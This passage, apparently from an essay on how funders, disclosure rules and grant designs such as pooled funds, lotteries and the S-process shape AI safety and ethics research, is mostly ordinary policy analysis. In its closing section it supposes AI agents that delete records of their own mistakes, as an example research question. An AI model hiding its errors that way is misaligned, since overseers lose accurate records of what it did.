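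Reviewers and conference officials influence which topics get published, and the rules for them are narrower. NeurIPS (2026) bars them from handling papers by people with the same employer, recent co-authors, relatives and former supervisors. The list doesn't include research grants, so a professor with a Google grant could review a paper by Google's staff unless the professor chose to report the grant as a conflict.

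### Preprints and forum posts

Much AI safety research first appears on arXiv, a public archive of papers that haven't been peer reviewed, or on websites such as the Alignment Forum. Neither requires a competing interests statement for posting. Cranor and colleagues consider preprint archives a "work in progress" on responsible research, because these archives lack the oversight of journals and conferences.

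Conference rules only partly ensure that researchers disclose their funding. NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint under their names during review but requires a funding statement only after acceptance. Other researchers may cite and build on the preprint for months before the statement appears. If NeurIPS rejects the paper, the preprint may stay on arXiv without one. Many authors acknowledge their funders voluntarily, but if a preprint names none, readers can't tell whether the work had no outside funding or the authors didn't disclose it.

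### The philosophers' letter

O'Connor and Callender's open letter to philosophy journals circulated in July 2026. It had more than 200 signatures by 12 July, according to the Chinese news report *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系* (许, 2026). The letter proposes that journals give authors a standard checklist and publish the answers with each paper. It also urges journals to add disclosures to papers they have already published, and to correct or retract papers where necessary if authors fail to disclose.

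Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* reproduces the central proposal, which covers ties such as grants, consulting, "personal investments in relevant companies" and close relationships with company employees. It also includes "in-kind access to data or models", which the machine learning conferences leave out. At least one journal already has a similar rule, as Philosophy of Science's *publishing ethics* requires every author to submit a competing interests declaration.

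The organisers worry that funding could skew research agendas as well as bias arguments. In one of their examples, a social media company funds philosophers to study whether content moderation violates free speech, which would draw attention away from misinformation. If the philosophers disclosed the money, readers would know about the company's interest, but they would still have to notice for themselves that few people were writing about misinformation.

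In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar accepts that journals should require disclosure but argues that professional incentives distort AI ethics more than company money does. According to Kumar, journals are far more likely to publish an article that criticises AI than one that praises it, and grants go to people who can describe ethical problems in need of study. On this view, a few philosophers with company money make the literature slightly less lopsided.

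Kumar also criticizes the Mellon Foundation, which dominates American funding for the humanities and has put social justice first in its grantmaking since 2020. Kumar cites a report in The Atlantic that applicants had twisted their research to fit this priority and that the foundation's staff had encouraged some to change focus. If the report is accurate, this philanthropy redirected research. Kumar thinks disclosing a Mellon grant would have little effect because most of an author's colleagues share the foundation's politics.

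Callender cited fossil fuels as well as tobacco as evidence that a funded minority can still have large effects. A handful of scientists had a massive effect on climate change denial, and industry-funded articles have reached Congress, local commissions and the media. Legislators who hear from one company-funded philosopher won't know that a hundred others disagree.

Neither side has the numbers to settle how one-sided AI ethics research is. Kumar doesn't count the critical and favourable papers, and nobody can reliably count the company-funded ones while most journals don't require authors to disclose such funding. A disclosure rule would at least make it possible to count the company-funded papers.

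Patrick Lin, a philosopher with industry ties, signed the letter but worried about the burden of disclosure. The National Science Foundation now requires applicants to enter every collaboration and affiliation separately on a form. Lin doubted that anyone could reconstruct who had paid for 20 years of conference trips, and warned that people could use the information against researchers in unintended ways. Lin suggested starting with disclosures that the law already requires or that academics already accept.

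O'Connor replied that the effort shouldn't stop philosophers from exposing attempts to influence them. Callender pointed out that drug companies once won over doctors with trips to places like the Bahamas. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, suggested a running register of each author's interests, so authors wouldn't have to write a new list for every paper.

A thorough statement can be short. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclosed their ties in a single paragraph, including conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta, a paid talk at Amazon, and Microsoft cloud credits given to a research centre. But there are only four of them, and they have few ties. A professor with a dozen company contracts would need to write a longer statement, and readers would have more reason to want it.

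### How often authors leave ties out

Some medical papers still lack disclosures, despite the field's long experience with disclosure rules. In *Can Data and A.I. Make it Easier to Manage the Impacts*, Adam Dunn, who studies health data, summarised a random sample of articles from journals that follow the medical editors' standards. Authors disclosed conflicts in 23% of the articles, and another 14% were missing disclosures. Some authors in the second group may have had nothing to declare, so the 14% doesn't measure hidden ties.

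To find hidden ties, someone has to compare the statements with other records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did this for their 295 papers on social media:

| What they looked for | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| A company tie declared as a competing interest | 13% |
| A company tie visible anywhere in the paper, including authors' employers | 20% |
| A company tie recent enough to disclose, from all the sources they checked | 49% |

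In 227 of the papers, the authors explicitly declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found company ties for about 95 (42%) of these.

Some authors may have left out ties because they honestly disagreed about what counts. The most common tie was earlier joint work with a company's employees, which many academics wouldn't consider a conflict. But the mix of funding, employment and joint work was similar whether or not authors had disclosed a tie, so they don't seem to have left out only the minor ones. The journals' time limits also differ, from three years at *Nature* to five at *Science*, so a Google grant that ended four years ago must be disclosed in *Science* but not in *Nature*.

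Disclosure didn't improve noticeably over time. Editors had recent company ties too, on 35% of the papers that had an academic editor. None of the published papers mentioned these ties, though the editors may have told the journals privately.

No comparable checks exist for AI safety papers. The nearest evidence is from *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, which found no funder for 53% of the machine learning papers in its sample, a larger share than in any other AI field it covered. It counts these papers as unfunded, but many of their authors must have had university salaries, stipends or free computing. The sample ends in 2022, so newer conference rules may have improved disclosure since then.

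### What happens after a disclosure

In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Daylian Cain and two colleagues found that disclosure can make advice worse. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who could examine it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The advisers who gained from high estimates exaggerated, and they exaggerated even more when they knew the participants would be told about their incentive. Participants who were told didn't discount the advice enough, and so made larger errors than those who weren't.

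One explanation is that a warning makes advisers feel entitled to push their own interests. Another is that they exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice. Either could affect a scientist writing a policy brief, but a journal article must also pass peer review, and readers can inspect its methods.

Disclosure can also discourage people from acquiring a conflict of interest. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein, who also worked on the coin study, advisers could choose whether to have the conflicting incentive, and more of them turned it down when they would have to disclose it. A professor can turn down company money too, though this is much harder if the alternative is to close the laboratory. If disclosure changes a research agenda, it probably does so mainly by influencing which funders researchers choose.

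Readers differ in how much they discount a paper with a conflict of interest. Shi, an editor at the competition policy site ProMarket, describes a study by John Barrios and colleagues in which experts and members of the public judged hypothetical papers. Experts discounted papers with conflicts less in their own field than in other fields, and the public discounted them more than experts did. The experts might trust colleagues too much, or they might be better at judging the work on its merits. Magali Eben, a competition law scholar whom Shi interviewed, believes she is more suspicious in her own field because she knows who might have paid.

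### How complete the grant lists are

Governments, philanthropies and companies publish very different amounts about their grants.

| Funder | What it publishes | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research councils | A public record of most awards, with recipient, amount and summary | Few awards carry a "safety" label, so someone has to sort them |
| UK AI Security Institute | Names of winning projects for its first programme, and totals for the Alignment Project | Detailed public descriptions for only some of the 60 alignment projects |
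| Coefficient Giving | A searchable list with recipient, purpose and usually the amount | Delays and missing grants, including its largest in AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation | Names of its 2025 recipients | No list of its 2026 AI safety grants by November |
| Frontier companies | Announcements of programmes and some winners | Gifts, credits, consulting and model access |

The research councils' records are the most useful for studying which topics get funded, because outsiders can classify the summaries themselves, as the Federation of American Scientists did with its sample of 500. Philanthropies' lists are better than their reputation for secrecy might suggest, but a one-line purpose such as "general support" doesn't show what the recipient studied.

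Companies' public lists of awards can omit most of their funding. Meta and Google both announce award winners, yet they provided most of the funding that Bak-Coleman and colleagues found disclosed publicly only on editors' CVs. Public lists cover open calls and fellowships, but a company can also give money directly to a professor. Meta and Google were also the largest funders in the sample, so one would expect them to account for much of the funding found only on CVs.

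These gaps distort any estimate of the funder mix. Suppose governments, philanthropies and companies each give a field $10 million, and public records show 90% of the government money, 80% of the philanthropic money and 15% of the company money. Companies would appear to provide 8% of the funding, when they provide a third. Manifund's *Trace* draws on public sources, so it has gaps like these.

Dunn proposes a public registry of all authors' funding and interests, linked to the identifiers that publishers already use for people and papers. Researchers could then study thousands of careers without searching CVs one by one. The registry would need information from funders as well as authors, or it would repeat the omissions in authors' statements.

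### Questions that nobody funded

Even honest and complete disclosure statements cover only the research that took place. Giorgio Monti, another competition law scholar whom Shi interviewed, has the impression from working in the field that companies readily fund research on the harm done by excessive regulation, but that nobody outside government pays for research on how to regulate better. Someone who read every disclosure in the field's journals would see many company names on papers about excessive regulation, but wouldn't know whether papers on better regulation were missing for lack of money or lack of interest.

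Company money can also influence the topics of papers it didn't fund. Eben suspects, though he has no data, that when companies pay for many studies claiming that regulation harms innovation, public funders end up paying for replies. Researchers who write a reply would correctly name a research council as their only funder, even though they took their question from the company-funded studies. In AI safety, the equivalent would be a publicly funded researcher who spends three years testing a company's preferred safety method because so many others are debating it.

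Funding statements also give only the funder's name. A professor funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund would name the fund, but wouldn't normally have to add that its main donor owns a stake in Anthropic.

Even a complete grant list leaves out the proposals that a funder rejected. Suppose two foundations each receive 100 proposals and fund 25, none of them about slowing AI development. One foundation rejected 20 proposals on that subject, and the other never received any. Their grant lists would not show this difference.

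Foundations could publish the number of applications and awards for each topic, which would reveal the difference without embarrassing anyone. The UK AI Security Institute has already published the total number of applications to the Alignment Project, so a breakdown by topic would be a small addition. The counts would still leave out researchers who didn't apply because they expected to be rejected.

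## Grants designed to limit the funder's choice of questions

A funder can still choose the subject of a study when its funding is disclosed. Some universities and funders have gone further than disclosure by accepting money on terms that limit what the payer can decide. A payer can shape research by selecting researchers who already suit it, redirecting researchers to new problems, or controlling what they publish. Most of these arrangements prevent only one or two of these.

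Control over publication is the easiest kind of funder control to ban. A researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, found that a generic thyroid drug worked as well as the branded one, but withdrew the paper from a journal at the last minute because the contract gave the study's corporate sponsor the final say over publication. The results eventually appeared. The University of California has since banned such contracts, but companies can still choose which drugs they pay academics to test.

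Pooling is also meant to block selection and redirection. Companies pay into a common fund, and the university decides who gets the money. Two institutions where Lisa Bero worked tried this, and according to the National Academies, companies withdrew their money from both, presumably because they would lose recognition and influence. A hospital kept its pool but told physicians afterwards whose money they had received and had them write thank-you notes.

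### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has kept companies paying into a shared fund since 1980. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act had required vehicle makers to test how emissions affect health. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and the result was "dueling, defensive science", in the words of HEI's then president, Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. They agreed to pay for an independent institute instead. National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023) describes how it works:

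1. **Money.** The EPA and the vehicle industry contribute equally to the core programme. The agency's share for 2015–2020 was $25 million, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).
2. **Board.** The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors approve HEI's board.
3. **Plan.** Every five years HEI writes a research plan, with suggestions from sponsors, scientists and environmental groups.
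4. **Projects.** The board appoints a research committee without needing the sponsors' approval. Nobody on it may work for the EPA or the core companies. The committee holds competitions and picks the winners.
5. **Results.** A separate committee, which had no part in the study, reviews the final report. HEI publishes all results with that committee's commentary, and researchers can also publish in journals without asking HEI.

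The sponsors therefore can't select researchers or control results. They can still influence what gets studied, because they approve the board, contribute to the plan, and decide whether to renew their funding when each plan ends. HEI also redirects some researchers through its competitions, though towards a plan that both sides have influenced. Its remit is pollution and health, so someone who wants to study road deaths needs another funder.

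HEI has published results that its industry sponsors can't have welcomed. In the late 1990s, the EPA was considering a new limit on fine particles, based largely on a Harvard study of six cities and an American Cancer Society study. HEI reanalysed the data at the request of the agency, the industry and Congress, and confirmed the original conclusions. It later funded three teams to study low levels of fine particles in 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans, and all three found links with ill health. But an HEI experiment that exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone found few effects on the heart and blood vessels.

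These mixed results are good evidence that sponsors don't control HEI's findings. They are weaker evidence that sponsors don't control its agenda, because they cover only the questions HEI asked, and the sponsors had urged it to study low levels of pollution. A better test would compare HEI's topics with those of air pollution researchers who have other funding.

The arrangement depends on a regulator that wants the answers. In January, Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency would stop calculating the monetary value of health benefits when it sets pollution limits. If avoided deaths carry less weight in the rules, both sponsors have less reason to pay for research that counts them. The agency has also been cancelling grants. Grant Witness' *EPA Report for Week of May 4, 2026* (2026) puts the total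 lost at $28.46 billion, although research can account for only a small part of that.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) seems to have kept both its sponsors, the EPA and vehicle makers, so far. It thanked government and industry for their "sustained support" in its 2025 annual report, and its research plan runs to 2030. If the EPA left, HEI's committees could carry on as before, but vehicle makers would supply all the core money and could close the institute by refusing to renew their funding.

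An AI version would need to give companies a reason to stay in the funding pool. Vehicle makers had a legal duty to test emissions, so HEI did work they would otherwise have had to arrange themselves. AI companies without a similar duty could leave as easily as the drug companies Bero describes.

### Paying for people instead of projects

A funder can also select a scientist and commit to letting them choose the topic. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American philanthropy, appointed biomedical researchers for five years at a time, usually renewed them at least once, and let them change direction. A typical project grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was shorter, followed an agreed plan, and was hard to renew if the plan failed.

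Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They measured how each group's work changed after the appointments, giving more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI investigators.

- **Success.** HHMI appointments raised scientists' output of papers by an estimated 39%, and their output of papers in the top 1% by citations by 96%.
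- **Failure.** HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work.
- **Novelty.** The subject keywords on their papers were newer, and differed more from the keywords on their earlier papers.

HHMI may have picked scientists who were already about to do their best work. That would explain the extra successes but not the extra failures, which look more like the result of taking risks. But the matching can't account for everything HHMI's selectors saw in a candidate. The blog Nintil suspects that the effect is too large to be true, and points out that HHMI funds a narrow elite, so the approach might not work as well for thousands of ordinary laboratories. HHMI investigators also gained prestige and generous funding along with their freedom, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

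Grants like HHMI's prevent a funder from redirecting researchers after it has chosen them, but they don't limit whom it can choose. A donor could appoint 20 professors who already work on interpretability, promise them complete freedom, and still shift the field, as the sponsor in Holman and Bruner's model did. The freedom can also frustrate a donor with good intentions, because someone appointed for their work on a neglected danger may be studying something else by the fourth year.

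Long, open grants may make it easier for scientists to change topic for their own reasons. Myers found that funders rarely pay for the months a laboratory spends learning a new subject, but an HHMI investigator can use the grant for that.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and a random draw picks the winners from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy have both used draws for small grants. Suppose 60 AI safety proposals pass review, six of them about legal liability, and the funder has money for 20. A panel that finds liability dull might fund none of the six. A draw would fund two on average, with a 92% chance of funding at least one.

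The draw prevents the funder from choosing among submitted proposals, but the funder can still influence what is submitted through the call for proposals. If the call asks for "technical research", the six liability proposals may never be submitted, and the wording can still change what everyone who applies proposes to study.

Lotteries could also save time if funders ask for less detail when they only need to sort acceptable proposals from weak ones. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a one-year fellowship with 300 applicants who each spend a day applying. Together they spend more research time than the fellowship pays for.

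A lottery would also make it much easier to measure a funder's influence. Winners and losers would differ only by chance, so any later difference in their topics that is too large to be luck must come from the grant. Applicants who narrowly lose an ordinary competition are a less reliable comparison group, because reviewers had some reason to score them lower. But comparing lottery winners with losers can't measure the effect of the call for proposals, a problem the Swedish study also had.

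### Several evaluators instead of one

The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads decisions among several evaluators, called recommenders. For every project they assess, each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. For example, a recommender might value a laboratory's first dollar at 10 points, falling steadily to 5 points by $200,000. If another project is worth a constant 7 points per dollar, the software gives the laboratory $120,000, when the value of its next dollar has also fallen to 7, and then funds the other project.

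The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their numbers until the final meeting. The donor uses similar numbers to decide how much money to allocate on each recommender's advice. A project can therefore get funding because one recommender strongly favors it, even if the others are unenthusiastic. A committee that averaged their scores would probably reject it.

This method protects unusual projects from a committee better than it protects them from the donor. In at least one round, donors could adjust the final amounts. The 2025 round had 12 recommenders but only one donor, Jaan Tallinn, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). It also had separate "Fairness" and "Freedom" tracks alongside the main one, which brought in evaluators with different concerns. How much these tracks widened the range of funded topics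 depends on how Tallinn's money was split among the three.

Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, lets any number of donors use a version of this method. Donors can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing money, but they can't veto each other's grants. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one is giving $9 million and the other $1 million, they pay $90,000 and $10,000 towards a $100,000 grant.

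The platform promises donors "full control", so it doesn't insulate researchers from them. Applicants benefit mainly because one form reaches several donors, any of whom can support a project the others dislike. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the evaluator thezvi wrote that the organisers expected about $20 million in grants in the first round. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among the expected donors, so a large share of the money would come from people who already dominated the field.

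Evaluators on Lightcone Commons earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them, or $100,000 on $5 million. This rewards good judgement but also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what donors already like. Evaluators also debate one another, which may correct mistakes but may also make their choices more alike.

Donors can add a theme to a general funding round. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a fund sponsored by the organisation Ought. These applications also enter the general round, so the theme may attract new people without excluding other subjects.

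### Taxing industry grants and ending matched funding

*Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (Kirkham, 2022) proposes rules for universities rather than for funders. One would prohibit matched funding, in which a university or public body adds its own money to a company's. Matching can turn a small grant from Facebook into a full doctoral scholarship, which gives the company influence over how the university spends its own money. Kirkham would also put a heavy charge on industry grants and spend the proceeds on other academics' research into subjects that companies are unlikely to fund.

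Suppose a university has $1 million of its own for research and a company offers another $1 million for topics it has chosen:

| Rule | Company's topics | Other topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The university matches the grant | $2 million | Nothing |
| No matching | $1 million | $1 million |
| No matching, and a 40% charge | $0.6 million | $1.4 million |

The charge leaves the company free to select and redirect researchers, but pays for other work to balance the effect. However, it could drive the company to a university that charges less, which would leave only $1 million for other topics. It also works only if the university spends the proceeds on that other work, and Kirkham complains that universities usually spend the surplus from industry grants on buildings and administration, or return it to the researcher who brought in the company.

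Other parts of the proposal would change how grant recipients are chosen. Companies would give to institutions instead of named professors, and independent reviewers would choose projects without knowing who had applied. Public funders often favour applicants who already have an industrial partner. Kirkham would have them award the grant first and find a partner afterwards, so that a professor without contacts at Microsoft has the same chance as one with them. Kirkham offers no data on how any of this would work, and a company that wants a particular expert's help might refuse to fund a stranger.

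Public funders are still combining their money with industry's. The National Science Foundation is putting $17.25 million into a programme run by the Laude Institute, alongside money from the technology industry. Andy Konwinski, a venture capitalist who co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, launched the institute. Eight teams get $250,000 each and six months to develop their projects, then compete for $10 million. Bak-Coleman objects that the permitted topics, such as retraining workers, lean towards industry's preferences. A government might well choose retraining too, so the topic alone doesn't prove that industry set the agenda. But if the public money had gone through the agency's own competitions, applicants could have proposed subjects outside Laude's list.

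### When the funder should choose

Each of these arrangements lets someone other than the funder choose the questions, and they may choose worse ones. A company may be the first to notice that its AI agents delete records of their mistakes, and can ask academics to study that, while a committee of professors might not hear of the problem for a year. The UK AI Security Institute's call for alignment research likewise gave economists a problem that few of them would have thought of, whereas a lottery can only draw from the ideas that applicants already have.

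Urgent work may also need someone to direct it. HEI's plan from 2019–2020 had nothing on COVID-19, though the institute later added several studies. In its early years, HEI had 49 projects under way and only four completed, according to *Air Quality Standards*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. That pace may be acceptable for air pollution, which harms people in similar ways from one decade to the next, but a study of an AI model could be obsolete before a committee had finished reviewing it.

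Peer reviewers have their own preferences. Kirkham, who wants to curb industry's influence, also calls ordinary research grants a form of censorship, because they let senior academics decide what junior ones get funding to study. A panel of machine learning professors may recognise a clever new benchmark more easily than a good two-year study of hospital staff. In Holman and Bruner's model, a public funder that rewarded productivity made the bias worse, even though it had no commercial interest in the result.

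A funder's knowledge is most useful when its interests match the public's. Customers and the company both want agents that keep honest records, so letting the company set the question does little harm. The company has much less reason to ask whether it should have released the agents at all. It could run its own call for research on the faulty records. For studies of when to delay a release, it could pay separately into a fund like HEI, co-sponsored by government.
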